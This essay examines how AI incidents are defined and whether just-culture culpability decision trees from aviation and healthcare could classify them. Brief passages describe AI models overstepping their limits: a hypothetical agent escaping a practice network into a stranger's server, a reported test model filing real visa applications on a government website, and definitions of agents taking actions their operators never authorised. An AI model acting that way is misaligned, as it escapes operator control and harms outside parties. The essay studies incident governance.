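# Classifying AI Incidents by Culpability for Learning-Oriented Incident Reporting

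## AI incidents, incident reports and just culture

An AI incident is an event in which the development, testing or use of an AI system contributed to harm. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025), a study of who takes responsibility after such events, mentions patrol robots that drove off homeless people and a helpline chatbot that advised people with eating disorders to diet. An incident report is a written account of such an event by someone who knows about it, addressed to an employer, a regulator, the keeper of a public database or anyone else who can act on it.

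Airlines and hospitals have used incident reports for much longer than AI companies have, and they found early on that the person who knows most about a failure is often the one who made the mistake, and so has good reason to keep quiet. They responded by adopting just culture, a workplace rule under which people are punished for gross negligence and deliberate harm but not for honest errors. Managers can apply this rule with a culpability decision tree, a fixed series of questions about intent, rules, circumstances and what peers would have done, which ends in a judgement of how blameworthy the act was. Whether such a tree could work for AI depends first on what counts as an AI incident, and the people who collect AI incidents disagree about that.

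### What counts as an incident

In aviation, an accident involves loss of life or substantial damage, while an incident is an event that substantially raises the risk of an accident. The AI Incident Database, a public archive of AI failures, illustrates the difference with a small fire in a cockpit. The fire is an incident if the crew puts it out quickly, but an accident if it burns them in the process. An aviation incident is therefore roughly a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

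In AI, "incident" increasingly means the harm itself, though not everywhere, and *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) found no consensus definition as of July 2025. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, has the strictest definition. Its paper *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), which drew on a review of more than 30 frameworks, standards and laws, reserves "AI incident" for events in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to actual harm. The harm may be to health, the running of critical infrastructure, legally protected rights, property, communities or the environment. An event that could plausibly lead to such harm, including a near miss, is an "AI hazard". The OECD uses both definitions in its news-based monitor, as described in *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents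 and Hazards Monitor*.

*Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as alleged harm, or near harm, to people, property or the environment in an event that implicates an AI system. The harm is "alleged" because the editors record public claims without ruling on them. An event "implicates" a system if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it, whether or not anybody was at fault. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the injury. A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power therefore counts, while one that detects its own fault and shuts down usually does not. The editors also presume that model errors confined to testing are not incidents.

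A third collection is the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies Repository (AIAAIC). Its 2025 definition, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) reproduces, covers only an event that "becomes public", a condition the other two collections lack. The event must also be sudden, amount to a crisis, emergency, loss or disruption, and have caused harm or been capable of causing it, so near misses count only if they become public. An earlier definition, which Agarwal and Nene (2025) quoted in *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, did not mention harm, and the repository's contents reflect that breadth. Agarwal and Nene found an entry on scientific journals that had published papers with AI-written introductions. It did not meet the OECD definition they were using because it concerned the ethics of the papers' writers and the journals' screening.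 They thought two entries on companies that had trained models on other people's images and videos might or might not qualify, depending on whose definition was used.

In October 2026, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA added a category of incident that does not depend on harm. Their *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which uses "super intelligence" to mean highly capable AI, defines a "control incident" as one in which one or more AI agents (systems that act on their own towards a goal) take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the limits their operator set. This applies whether or not anyone outside is affected. A control near-miss stops short of this but carries a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of it. If an attacker planted the instruction, the agencies do not treat the resulting action as the primary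 cause of a control incident because, in their terms, the agent was following orders, even though they came from the wrong person.

Suppose an agent under test escapes a practice network and gets into a stranger's server, where an administrator cuts the connection before the agent changes anything. The US agencies would call this a control incident. The OECD would probably call it a hazard, though a lawyer might argue that the intrusion already breached somebody's rights. Atherton and McGregor's rules would admit it as near harm because an outsider stepped in, but would usually exclude it if the agent's own safeguards had ended the session. AIAAIC could list it only if it became public. Incident counts from these sources therefore measure different things. The choice of definition also has legal weight in some places. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* points out that, as regulation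 spreads, the definition also determines who has which obligations and liabilities.

None of the definitions explains why an event happened, so investigators look for contributing factors, the conditions that each made an incident more likely or more severe. James Reason (1997) gives a fictional example in *Engineering a Safety Culture*. An aircraft is taxiing at a busy airfield while its crew talks to the company by radio about load figures. The mood between the two pilots is poor. The co-pilot feels overloaded, does not manage to tell the captain, and leaves out the checks before take-off. When the captain sets take-off power, a horn warns that the flaps have not been set, and the crew abandons the take-off. Reporting only that the co-pilot forgot the checks would be accurate but nearly useless, because the next co-pilot will face the same radio traffic at the same moment. The choice of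 definition can also exclude events like this one, from which airlines learn. A similar event with an AI system at the controls would usually fall outside the AI Incident Database because a built-in safeguard caught the error.

### Two purposes of a report

People want incident reports both to prevent a recurrence and to decide who must answer for the harm. Both purposes are legitimate, but they draw on the same facts. To prevent the next failure, investigators need to hear what the people involved saw, what they believed and which warning they ignored, preferably soon and in their own words. Those admissions can also be used to assign responsibility. Hoefer (2026) points out in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that an AI company's candid report may set out what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew at the time, and that it would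 be as useful to a plaintiff or prosecutor as to a safety engineer.

Punishing people for incidents can stop the reports that an organisation needs to learn from. For example, a delivery driver backs into a low post in the depot yard because a newly parked trailer hides it from her mirrors. She tells her manager, who takes the repair out of her wages. The next two drivers to hit the post touch up the paint and say nothing, so the manager believes the yard is safe and nobody moves the trailer. Docking the first driver's pay may have been fair if she was careless, but it discouraged the next two drivers from reporting, and their reports would have shown that the fault lay in the yard. O'Leary and Chappell, aviation specialists quoted by Reason, warn that disciplining a single reporter could stop the flow of useful reports, even after a scheme has run well for years.

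AI incident databases have little of this inside information. They cover many industries and have no investigators like aviation's, so they depend on press reports, which several critics cited in *From Incidents to Insights* find too thin to help developers avoid repeating mistakes. Insiders also have little reason to contribute. Agarwal and Nene submitted an incident to both the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC and found that reporting to either was voluntary and unrewarded. By May 2024 the AI Incident Database held 657 incidents, about half of them submitted by four named people who diligently collected news. As far as the public record shows, the engineers who could explain why a system failed had mostly told nobody.

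### Why people report

Reason argues that when accidents are rare, an organisation stays alert only by collecting information on its smaller failures and near misses. That information has to come from the people in direct contact with the danger. Before reporting, they will weigh the extra work, their doubts that anyone will act on the report and, above all, the risk of getting themselves or a colleague into trouble. Whether they report therefore depends on how the organisation handles blame, and in particular on whether they know, and trust, where it draws the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct. Reason uses the term "just culture" for a culture in which people know and trust that line.

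His main evidence comes from airlines. British Airways told its flight crews that it would not normally discipline anyone over an incident they reported, unless they had taken a risk that no reasonably prudent employee with the same training and experience would have taken. The reporting scheme began in 1990, and by 1995 the rate at which crews filed safety reports had more than tripled. The number of reports the airline rated high or severe risk fell by two-thirds between the first half of 1993 and the first half of 1995.

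Those figures are consistent with the argument but do not prove it, because there was no comparison airline and the promise about discipline was one measure among several. Reason lists five things that determine how many reports come in and how good they are: protection from discipline, confidentiality, a separation between those who collect reports and those who can punish, quick and useful feedback, and a form that is easy to fill in. More reports also do not necessarily mean fewer accidents. In a Swedish workplace study that Reason describes, a new reporting scheme produced more suggestions for improvement from staff but no significant fall in the accident rate. After a follow-up in which participants learned to recognise critical incidents, injuries became 56 per cent less severe, though accidents were as frequent as before. Reason concludes that people must know very clearly what an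 incident is before reporting does much good. This is a problem for AI incident reporting, which has at least four definitions of an incident.

In the 1990s many organisations described themselves as having a no-blame culture, in which nobody would be punished for an error. Reason thought this a step forward from punishing everyone but "neither feasible nor desirable". In his foreword to the Global Aviation Information Network's *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), he names two weaknesses. A no-blame culture had no way to deal with people who wilfully, and often repeatedly, did things that most observers would recognise as dangerous, and it never tried to distinguish culpable acts from innocent ones. He had argued in 1997 that workers notice both failings and stop believing in a blanket amnesty, because covering sabotage and drunkenness along with honest slips offends most people's sense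 of justice.

The opposite policy, punishing people for any serious lapse, is no better. In *Alidair v. Taylor*, a British dismissal case of 1978, the judge Lord Denning held that some jobs require such skill, and a lapse in them has such grave consequences, that a single failure can justify dismissal. Reason replies that every pilot and control-room operator is fallible, so on this principle they should all lose their jobs sooner or later. A just culture reserves punishment for the few acts that deserve it, though how few is uncertain. In the 2004 foreword, Reason estimated that aviation organisations judged only around 10 per cent of contributing acts culpable, but he called this a general indication, gave no data, and took it from organisations that had only begun to separate culpable acts from blameless ones. If the figure is even roughly right, most people who make a mistake could report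 it safely, provided they can tell in advance whether it would be judged culpable, which a decision tree is meant to help them do.

### From pilots and nurses to AI

The matter became pressing in 2026, when several AI labs disclosed that models under test had entered real systems. Hoefer reports that a model Anthropic was testing could not load a practice copy of a government form, found the real one on a State Department website, and filed 20 incomplete visa applications there in May and August. In October a White House task force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, and within days the US agencies published their definition of a control incident.

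Someone who receives such a disclosure will want to know what kind of failure it describes, and failures could be sorted into three classes. Developer negligence covers failures that reasonable care by the developer, or by those acting for it, would have prevented. Model-driven deviation covers incidents in which the model's behaviour departed from what its developer intended or its instructions allowed. Unforeseeable error covers failures that a careful developer could not have anticipated with the knowledge available at the time. Reason's tree, a fault classification built for pilots and nurses, may not sort AI incidents well into these classes. He designed it for single acts by individual people, and its main questions concern what the person intended. An AI incident usually involves a company as well as a model, and both may have contributed. For example, NIST, NSA and CISA describe a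 control incident in which an agent exploits a misconfiguration introduced by human error. This looks like both negligence and deviation, but a tree that must end in one verdict would have to leave one of them out.

It is unclear whether developers would disclose more if such a classification existed. Reason's mechanism worked on employees, and the promise came from the party they had most reason to fear. British Airways could reassure its pilots because it was the one that would discipline them. An AI company that reports its own failure has to think about courts, regulators, customers and investors, and a decision tree that its own staff drew up binds none of them. A finding of "unforeseeable error" might protect the company, but its own finding of "developer negligence" could give a plaintiff strong evidence against it.

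## How a culpability decision tree works

Reason, a psychologist at the University of Manchester, published a culpability decision tree in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, and the British health service, the Finnish transport regulator and American hospitals have based their own trees on it. He designed it for acts that had contributed to an accident or a serious near miss. An accident in a complex organisation usually involves several unsafe acts, often by different people, so managers go through the tree once for each act and can reach several verdicts for one accident.

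### Reason's questions in order

The tree has five main questions, some with a follow-up, and managers stop at the first answer that leads to a verdict. The verdicts below are listed from most to least culpable.

| Question | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Did the person intend both the act and its consequences? | Yes | Sabotage, malevolent damage, suicide |
| Was the person under the influence of an unauthorised substance? | Yes, with no medical reason | Substance abuse without mitigation |
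| | Yes, because of a medical condition | Substance abuse with mitigation |
| Did the person knowingly violate safe operating procedures? | Yes, and the procedures were available, workable, intelligible and correct | Possible reckless violation |
| | Yes, but the procedures were not all of these | System-induced violation |
| Does the act pass the substitution test? | No, and training, selection and experience were adequate | Possible negligent error |
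| | No, but training, selection or experience was deficient | System-induced error |
| Does the person have a history of unsafe acts? | Yes | Blameless error, but training or counselling indicated |
| | No | Blameless error |

The first question is whether the worker intended both the act and its result. A worker who meant to open a valve and flood the building has committed sabotage, which Reason thought an employer probably could not deal with internally. Everyone else goes on to the second question, including workers who did something they had not meant to do, such as pressing the wrong button or forgetting a step, and workers who did what they meant to do but got a result they had not wanted.

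Reason illustrates the question about substances with a Boeing 747 that was descending towards Nairobi in the mid-1970s. The co-pilot heard "seven five zero zero" as "five zero zero zero" and set the autopilot to level out at 5,000 feet, about 300 feet below the airfield. Only the captain's quick reaction prevented a crash when the aircraft came out of cloud little more than 200 feet above the ground. The co-pilot had been treating himself for a tapeworm with unauthorised drugs that caused drowsiness. Reason calls this reprehensible but less blameworthy than drinking or taking drugs for pleasure, so it counts as substance abuse with mitigation.

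The third question concerns rules. If good procedures were available and the person deliberately ignored them, the act is classed as a possible reckless violation. It is only "possible" because recklessness in law means deliberately taking an unjustifiable risk, and managers must still decide whether this risk was unjustifiable. If the procedure was wrong or unworkable, the person may have had to break it to get the job done, and the fault lies more with the system. Reason suggests that a "jury" of the person's peers could decide this. For a slip, managers ask what the person was doing when it happened. A driver who presses the wrong pedal while knowingly speeding is more culpable than one who does so at the legal limit, because breaking a rule makes errors more likely and their consequences worse.

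People who reach the fourth question were neither intoxicated nor knowingly breaking a rule. Managers then apply the substitution test, which Neil Johnston proposed in 1995. They imagine somebody from the same line of work, with comparable qualifications and experience, in the person's place, and ask whether this substitute would probably have behaved differently, given how events unfolded and how they looked at the time. If not, Johnston argued, blame serves only to hide faults in the system and punish one of its victims. Reason suggested also asking the person's peers whether they could be sure that they would not have done much the same.

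Reason words the test differently in his tree. He asks whether a well-motivated and equally competent colleague *could* have made the same kind of error, whereas Johnston asked what the colleague *would* probably have done. Anyone who borrows the test has to choose between the two versions, and the choice matters for rare slips. If one competent nurse in fifty would misread a certain label, a nurse who misread it would pass Reason's version and fail Johnston's.

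A person can fail the test without being negligent. A technician miswired a signal box before the Clapham Junction rail disaster, and Reason judges that he would have failed the test because a properly trained colleague would have done the job differently. But the technician was hardworking and largely self-taught, and he had picked up his bad habits because nobody had trained or supervised him adequately. His error therefore counts as system-induced. Managers consider negligence only when they find no such deficiency in training or supervision. Reason describes negligence as bringing about a result that a "reasonable and prudent" person would have foreseen and avoided.

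The last question, about earlier unsafe acts, does not affect blame for the current one. Some people are more absent-minded than others. Reason notes that absent-mindedness has nothing to do with intelligence, but it is unhelpful in a pilot, who may need more training or a different job.

The order of the questions affects the verdicts. Suppose a co-pilot who has been drinking mishears an altitude that sober pilots also often mishear. If managers began with the substitution test, he would pass it, and they might never consider his drinking. In Reason's order, they consider it before the test. The same order can be hard on people who break rules, because someone who knowingly broke a workable rule receives a verdict at the third question and never reaches the substitution test, even if every colleague breaks that rule too. Reason partly recognised this. He drew a dotted line between the test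 and the system-induced violation, and wrote that something like the test "clearly has a part to play" there, but did not explain how managers should apply it.

In 2001 Reason and Hobbs added a foresight test, which the Global Aviation Information Network describes. Managers ask whether the person knowingly did something that an average operator would recognise as making a safety-critical error more likely, such as clowning around, continuing to work while exhausted after a double shift or using equipment known to be substandard. A yes suggests culpability, but managers must still apply the substitution test, because the person may have had other reasons. A mechanic who used a worn tool because the company supplied no other might pass it.

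Reason drew his firmest line between substance abuse with mitigation and substance abuse without it. In his view, malevolent damage and the dangerous use of drink or drugs without mitigation deserve severe sanctions, possibly from a court. The verdicts from "substance abuse with mitigation" to "possible negligent error" require careful judgement, and the rest are blameless unless there are unusual aggravating factors. He did not say what the sanctions should be.

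### Marx's three behaviours

David Marx, an American engineer and lawyer who had worked on aircraft maintenance errors, went further and attached a response to each verdict. His scheme began with four categories: human error, negligence, recklessness and the intentional violation of a rule. Marx (2001) set them out in *Patient Safety and the "Just Culture"*, a primer for hospital executives, and warned that one act could belong to several of them.

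One of Marx's examples is a phlebotomist, a technician who draws blood, on an early morning shift. Her patient complains about the bright lights, so she turns them off and labels the tubes at the nurses' station, although she knows the rules require her to do it at the bedside. At the station she mistakes another tube for one of hers and puts this patient's name on it, and the patient later has a moderately severe reaction to a transfusion. Marx classifies this as human error, negligence and a knowing violation all at once, but not as recklessness, because she saw no significant risk in labelling the tubes there.

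He contrasts her with a laboratory technologist who was on bad terms with her supervisor. To avoid asking the supervisor for a required second check, she forged a colleague's initials and issued the blood. It was the correct blood and nobody came to harm, but Marx considers this the most culpable of his cases because she knew what risk she was taking. Until recently, a hospital in Texas had instead given nurses points for each medication error, and a nurse with more than 55 could lose her job. A patient's death alone added 70 points, while an intoxicated nurse who happened to harm nobody might have received only 10 to 20. Marx argues that punishment deters people who knowingly take risks but does little to deter those who never meant to err, so discipline should depend on the risk a person chose to take.

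David Marx had three categories by the time of his 2007 PSNet interview, *In Conversation with...David Marx, JD*. *The Differences Between Human Error, At-Risk Behavior, and Reckless Behavior Are Key*, an article from the US patient-safety organisation ECRI, defines each category and gives the response to it.

Human error is inadvertent, like transposing two digits of a dose. The manager consoles the person and redesigns the work so that the slip becomes less likely or less harmful. At-risk behaviour is a choice by somebody who does not see the risk, or who wrongly believes it is insignificant or justified. The manager coaches the person by talking through the risk, finding out why they took the shortcut and removing whatever rewarded it. ECRI distinguishes coaching from counselling, which puts an employee on notice and is often the first step towards discipline. Reckless behaviour is a choice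 to disregard a risk that the person knows is substantial and unjustifiable, and it calls for discipline, from a reprimand to dismissal.

The later scheme no longer lists negligence. It classes inadvertent lapses that Marx had called negligent as human error, and careless shortcuts as at-risk behaviour, so a manager who follows it would not normally punish either.

The main disagreement between the two schemes concerns people who break rules. Reason's third question is whether they knew they were breaking a safe procedure, while Marx's is whether they understood the danger. One US airline had found that more than half of its maintenance mishaps involved a knowing violation of company policy, and Marx attributed most of these to habits that staff had developed without realising how much they increased the risk. If every such violation led to punishment, he argued, employees would report that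 they had followed the procedure, and the airline would never learn about the habits. However, Marx's test is harder to apply. A manager can use training records to establish whether an employee knew a rule, but it is much harder to establish what the employee believed about the danger, and an employee who fears dismissal has a strong incentive to deny having seen any.

Marx's line between at-risk and reckless behaviour also depends on local custom. In the 2007 interview he says that everyone would call it reckless for a doctor to enter an operating theatre without scrubbing. But doctors on their rounds clean their hands as the standards require only about half the time, and this counts as at-risk behaviour because hospitals tolerate it. A hospital may declare it reckless to skip the "time out", a safety pause before surgery, but he thinks this will fail unless the hospital then acts on it.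 This is fair to employees, who can hardly know that a habit is forbidden if nobody has ever objected to it. However, the more widespread a dangerous habit becomes, the less any one person can be disciplined for it, so the scheme depends on managers to coach people out of such habits before somebody gets hurt.

### The British and Finnish versions

NHS England's *A just culture guide* adapted Reason's tree in 2018 and replaced an earlier tree by the National Patient Safety Agency. Managers worked through five tests: deliberate harm, health, foresight, substitution and mitigating circumstances. The health test covered substance abuse and physical and mental illness. Under the foresight test, managers asked whether the protocol was workable and whether it was "in routine use", a condition that Reason's tree lacks. Under the substitution test, they asked whether peers would behave the same way,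 whether the person had missed training that the others received and whether senior staff had failed to supervise.

The NHS's larger change was to make every exit from the tree lead to questions about the wider system. If no workable protocol was in routine use, or if peers would have done the same, the NHS advised that singling out the individual was unlikely to be appropriate and that the investigation should identify wider changes. Reason had made a similar point, but only in his system-induced verdicts. Under the NHS version, even after a finding of deliberate harm, someone still had to find out why patients had not been protected. UMMS (2020), a US hospital group that combined Reason's questions with Marx's three behaviours, likewise tells managers to "also assess for system failure" after each of the three.

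NHS England excluded the guide from safety investigations. Investigators were to look for lessons without assigning blame, and managers were to use the guide only if they already suspected that an individual member of staff needed support or management to work safely.

NHS England's *Being fair tool* (2025) has replaced the guide, as the Academy for Healthcare Science announced in *NHS England launch "Being Fair" tool for fair responses to safety incidents*. The new tool has stricter conditions for use. A review of the wider system must have started and raised concerns about an individual's conduct, and a patient-safety specialist and a personnel specialist must apply the tool together. If a crime is suspected of causing a death or life-changing harm, the case goes to the police instead.

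The tool also reorders the questions, putting the substitution test first, followed by foresight, deliberate harm, health and mitigating circumstances. If peers would have acted the same way, managers stop examining the individual and return to the system review, unless they still suspect recklessness, wilful neglect or malice. They also return to the system review if they do not know whether the person received the relevant training or proper supervision. Reason's tree has no branch for "unknown", so managers who lack a fact have to guess or wait.

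Under this order, most staff face no questions about their motives, drinking or health. But someone who was drunk could pass the substitution test, a gap that Reason's order had closed. The exception for suspected recklessness covers that case only if managers are already suspicious.

Traficom, the Finnish transport and communications agency, stayed much closer to the original, keeping Reason's order and his nine verdicts in its aviation chart. The chart is for cases in which an organisation must check whether misconduct was deliberate or grossly negligent. Traficom chose the lenient wording of the substitution test: *could* a person with similar education and experience act in a similar way? It also narrowed the last question from any unsafe acts to similar situations in the past, and it describes a system-induced error as one with contributing organisational factors. The organisation's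 share of responsibility therefore appears mainly in two of the nine verdicts, whereas both NHS versions combine the judgement of the individual with a wider inquiry.

### One missed check, several verdicts

A nurse gives the man in bed four an antibiotic prescribed for the man in bed five. Hospital rules require her to check two identifiers, name and date of birth, against the patient's wristband before every dose. The check takes a few seconds and she knows the rule. She skips it because she has looked after both men all week and is sure she knows them, and every other nurse on the ward skips it for the same reason. She is sober and well, and the patient comes to no harm.

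Under the 2018 NHS guide, her managers find no intention to cause harm and no health problem. A workable protocol exists but is not in routine use, so they stop at the foresight test. Action against her alone is unlikely to be appropriate, and the hospital has to find out why a whole ward stopped checking wristbands.

The guide leads to a different outcome if all her colleagues do check wristbands, even though her act, its result and her belief are the same as before. The protocol is now in routine use and she knowingly departed from it, so the managers go on to the substitution test. Her peers would not have done the same, she had received the training, and her supervisors had done their job. With no mitigating circumstances either, the guide leads to action directed at her, which could mean retraining, closer supervision or disciplinary proceedings. The 2025 tool gives the same two outcomes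 in fewer steps, because in the first case the process ends at the opening question.

Reason's tree, followed strictly, classifies both cases the same way. She knowingly broke a procedure that was available, workable, intelligible and correct, which is a possible reckless violation whatever her colleagues do. The Finnish chart gives the same result. A sympathetic manager could still help her in the first case, either by following the dotted line to the substitution test or by citing Reason's allowance that a routine shortcut may become so automatic that nobody consciously decides to take it. But two managers could reasonably disagree about whether to use either option. In a 2004 redesign for Shell, which the Global Aviation Information Network reproduces, the psychologist Patrick Hudson gave "routine violation" its own column and prescribed coaching for people at all levels who had condoned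 it.

Marx gives the most weight to what the nurse believed. In the interview, he gives a typical example of at-risk behaviour in which nurses skip the two identifiers because they know their patients, so in the first case her manager would coach her and everyone else on the ward. In the second case she would probably still get coaching if she honestly thought the shortcut was safe, although a manager may find that harder to believe when nobody else was taking it. If she had known that the two men were easy to confuse and had gone ahead anyway to finish her shift early, her behaviour could count as reckless.

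### How many acts are culpable

Reason expected most people assessed with his tree to be cleared. In 1997 he wrote that perhaps 90 per cent or more of unsafe acts are blameless, giving no basis beyond "experience suggests". In 2004 he put the culpable share at around 10 per cent, again without documenting it. The two estimates differ because the 2004 figure covers only acts that somebody had found culpable, while the remaining tenth in 1997 included the whole grey area, where managers might still excuse the person.

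The estimate appears in yet another form in Boeing's magazine *AERO*, which credits Reason with the view that 10 to 20 per cent of the actions behind bad events are "due to individual issues", such as complacency, and that the rest come from the system. But an action can be due to an individual without being blameworthy. A mechanic's momentary forgetfulness is an individual issue, and under Reason's tree it would usually be blameless.

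The airline figure that Marx reported is also hard to reconcile with the figure of nine blameless acts in ten. If more than half of the mishaps at one airline involved a knowing violation, a strict reading of Reason's tree would put many of those acts in the grey area or beyond it. The two figures do not directly contradict each other, because one is a share of mishaps and the other is a share of single acts. But the share of blameless acts must depend heavily on how managers treat rules that everybody breaks.

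In *Classifying Unsafe Health and Care Behaviors in the Context of Just Culture*, Lorenzo, Gil-Hernández and colleagues (2026) showed animated scenes of unsafe care to 449 people in Spain, including health professionals, managers, journalists and patient representatives. Participants chose "reckless" in 25.9 per cent of their classifications. This share is much higher than Reason's estimate but does not refute it, because the researchers picked scenes to cover all three of Marx's behaviours, not to reflect how often each occurs in a hospital. Participants also matched the researchers' own classification only 48.4 per cent of the time.

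## Whether different judges reach the same verdict

A decision tree can sort incidents reliably only if different people who apply it to the same facts usually reach the same verdict. In the Spanish study by Lorenzo and colleagues, participants matched the researchers only 48.4 per cent of the time. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often people choosing among three categories would agree by chance. Researchers usually correct for chance agreement with a statistic called Cohen's kappa.

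### Measuring agreement

The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and a negative value means less.

Suppose two raters sort 100 AI incidents into developer negligence, model-driven deviation and unforeseeable error. Each puts 40 incidents in the first class, 40 in the second and 20 in the third, and they give the same label to 70 of them. If they had labelled at random in those proportions, they would have agreed on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.36 of the incidents. Kappa measures how far the raters got from chance agreement to perfect agreement. Here it is (0.70 − 0.36) / (1 − 0.36), or about 0.53, which statisticians conventionally call "moderate".

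Matching totals can make labels look more reliable than they are. Both raters count 40 cases of negligence, yet they disagree on the labels of 30 of the 100 incidents. If one rater labelled company A's incidents and the other labelled company B's, an apparent difference between the companies might come only from the raters. Using one rater for both does not solve the problem, because even random errors shrink real differences. If negligence truly accounts for 60 per cent of A's incidents and 20 per cent of B's, a rater who recognises 70 per cent of negligent cases but also calls 15 per cent of the others negligent will report 48 per cent for A and 26 per cent for B. The gap shrinks from 40 points to 22.

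Raw agreement is especially misleading when one category is rare. If two raters each call 5 incidents in 100 reckless, and only one incident is on both lists, they agree on 92. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is only about 0.16, because two people who rarely choose "reckless" will agree on most incidents whatever the reports contain.

### How far raters agree

Lorenzo and colleagues did not report kappa, but their published counts imply a value of about 0.19 between the participants and the reference classification. Participants matched the reference for 67.4 per cent of the reckless behaviours, 48.3 per cent of the honest errors and 46.0 per cent of the at-risk behaviours. They also often called other behaviour reckless, which makes the higher figure for recklessness weaker evidence that they could distinguish it. Of their 677 verdicts of "reckless", only 120 concerned behaviour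 that the reference classified as reckless, while 390 concerned at-risk behaviour and 167 honest errors.

The study probably made agreement look worse than it would be in everyday use. The researchers deliberately chose behaviours near the boundaries between categories. They also compared answers with their own consensus, which they had reached after a pilot with 60 health professionals. They did not present that consensus as an independently validated standard, so some of the answers counted as wrong may have been defensible.

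Doctors also disagree about whether medical care caused a patient's bad outcome, a question that comes before blame. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, gave 30 trained physicians the same 319 case reports. One physician attributed 7 per cent of the outcomes to medical care and another 68 per cent. The median kappa between pairs of physicians was 0.26, and there was no outcome that all 30 attributed to care. Neither the physicians' experience nor their country explained the differences.

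Forster and colleagues estimated from the pattern of ratings that an average reviewer recognised about 64 per cent of the outcomes that care had caused and correctly ruled out care as the cause of about 83 per cent of the rest. If people judging culpability were equally accurate, and a tenth of unsafe acts were truly culpable, as Reason thought, they would call about 22 per cent of acts culpable. About seven in ten of those verdicts would be wrong, because they would wrongly blame about 17 per cent of the acts that were not culpable, and those acts would be nine-tenths of the total.

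Some evidence points the other way. In *Peer reviewer agreement for major anesthetic mishaps* (1988), 42 anaesthesiologists reviewed 48 reports and agreed more than chance could plausibly explain (P < 0.0001) on whether care had been appropriate and whether there had been human error. But with so many reviewers, even modest agreement would pass that test, so the result doesn't show that a single reviewer is reliable.

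Sam Cromie of Trinity College Dublin asked maintenance staff at an aviation company what discipline they would impose, a question none of these studies covered. In one scenario from his presentation, *Just Culture's shifting "line in the sand"*, a junior technician called George damaged a part worth $200,000 by using an unapproved tool. Staff could choose anything from no discipline to dismissal. A fuller version added that the company stocked only one of the correct tools, that George would have had to wait an hour for it, that senior colleagues often used the unapproved one and that his manager had just told him to hurry. Cromie concluded that staff reasoned much as just culture recommends, but started from different levels of severity. North American staff were more punitive than Europeans, newer employees more than long-serving ones, and operational staff more than managers. The presentation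 does not give the size of these differences.

Cromie also points out that an organisation decides culpability in stages, and that the facts are not fixed at the start. Somebody first has to treat the incident as possibly culpable, then gather information, write it up and interpret it with others. An investigator who never asked how many tools were in stock would judge George on different facts from one who did. Studies that give every rater the same file leave out disagreements about what belongs in it.

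### How a bad result changes the verdict

Raters can also agree with each other and be wrong, if the same irrelevant fact sways all of them. The best-documented example is outcome bias, judging the same decision more harshly because its result was worse. In 1988 Baron and Hershey asked students to evaluate medical decisions and gambles, telling them everything the decision-maker had known and how each case had turned out. The students rated the thinking as better when the outcome was good, although those who were asked said outcomes should not count.

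Experts do this too. In *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991) took 21 real cases in which an anaesthetic had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. They divided the cases between 112 practising anaesthesiologists. Making the injury permanent lowered the share of "appropriate" ratings by about 30 percentage points, and making it temporary raised the share by about as much.

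Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, added a group of raters who did not learn the outcome. They recruited 191 Dutch emergency physicians and general practitioners and randomly assigned the outcome each would read.

| Case | Rated adequate, bad outcome | Rated adequate, no outcome given | Rated adequate, good outcome |
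|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal pain | 44% | 84% | 88% |
| Trauma | 9% | 31% | 43% |
| Chest pain | 5% | 8% | 24% |

In a fourth case, where the doctor in the story handled a headache excellently, the outcome made no significant difference. Outcome bias may therefore matter most when the care is open to criticism, which is also when people are likely to need a decision tree. A bad result made good care look inadequate in the abdominal case, and a good result made poor care look acceptable to more doctors in the chest-pain case. An organisation that reviews near misses leniently because nobody was hurt is also letting a good result excuse poor care.

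The effect was much smaller in *Investigators are human too* (Lea, Budworth and colleagues, 2025), which showed 212 people three hospital incidents along with an investigation's findings. Each person read one incident that ended in little or no harm, one in severe harm and one in death, and the researchers varied which incident had which ending. On a five-point scale of staff responsibility, the average rose only from 2.99 for little or no harm to 3.25 for death. However, the number of patient-safety experts who recommended a punitive response rose from 6 to 10 out of 41, and the proportion of healthcare staff who did so doubled to about a quarter. The explanation of contributing factors may have reduced participants' bias, but this study differs from the Dutch one in too many ways to be sure.

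Responsibility ratings varied more with who was judging than with whether the patient died. Members of the public gave staff an average rating of 3.67, while safety experts without a clinical background gave 2.66. This gap is about four times the difference in ratings between cases with no harm and cases where the patient died.

A related problem is hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate how predictable a result was once it is known. In 1975 Fischhoff and Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various events before President Nixon visited China and the Soviet Union, and later asked them to recall their estimates. For the events they believed had happened, the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they had. Plaum and colleagues found a similar distortion in doctors. Those who knew that the patient with abdominal pain had done badly put the probability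 of a bad outcome at 32 per cent, while those who did not know the outcome put it at 15 per cent. Hindsight bias is a particular danger for a class such as unforeseeable error, because a rater who knows that a system failed will tend to think that a careful developer would have foreseen the failure.

### Who draws the line

In *Just culture*, the safety researcher Sidney Dekker (2008) argues that culpability is not a property of the act but something people create afterwards by describing the act in one way rather than another. He therefore rejects the assumption, implied by talk of bias and error, that there is a correct verdict. The description that prevails is usually the one favoured by whoever has the power to decide. On this view, who gets to draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct is a more important question than where to draw it.

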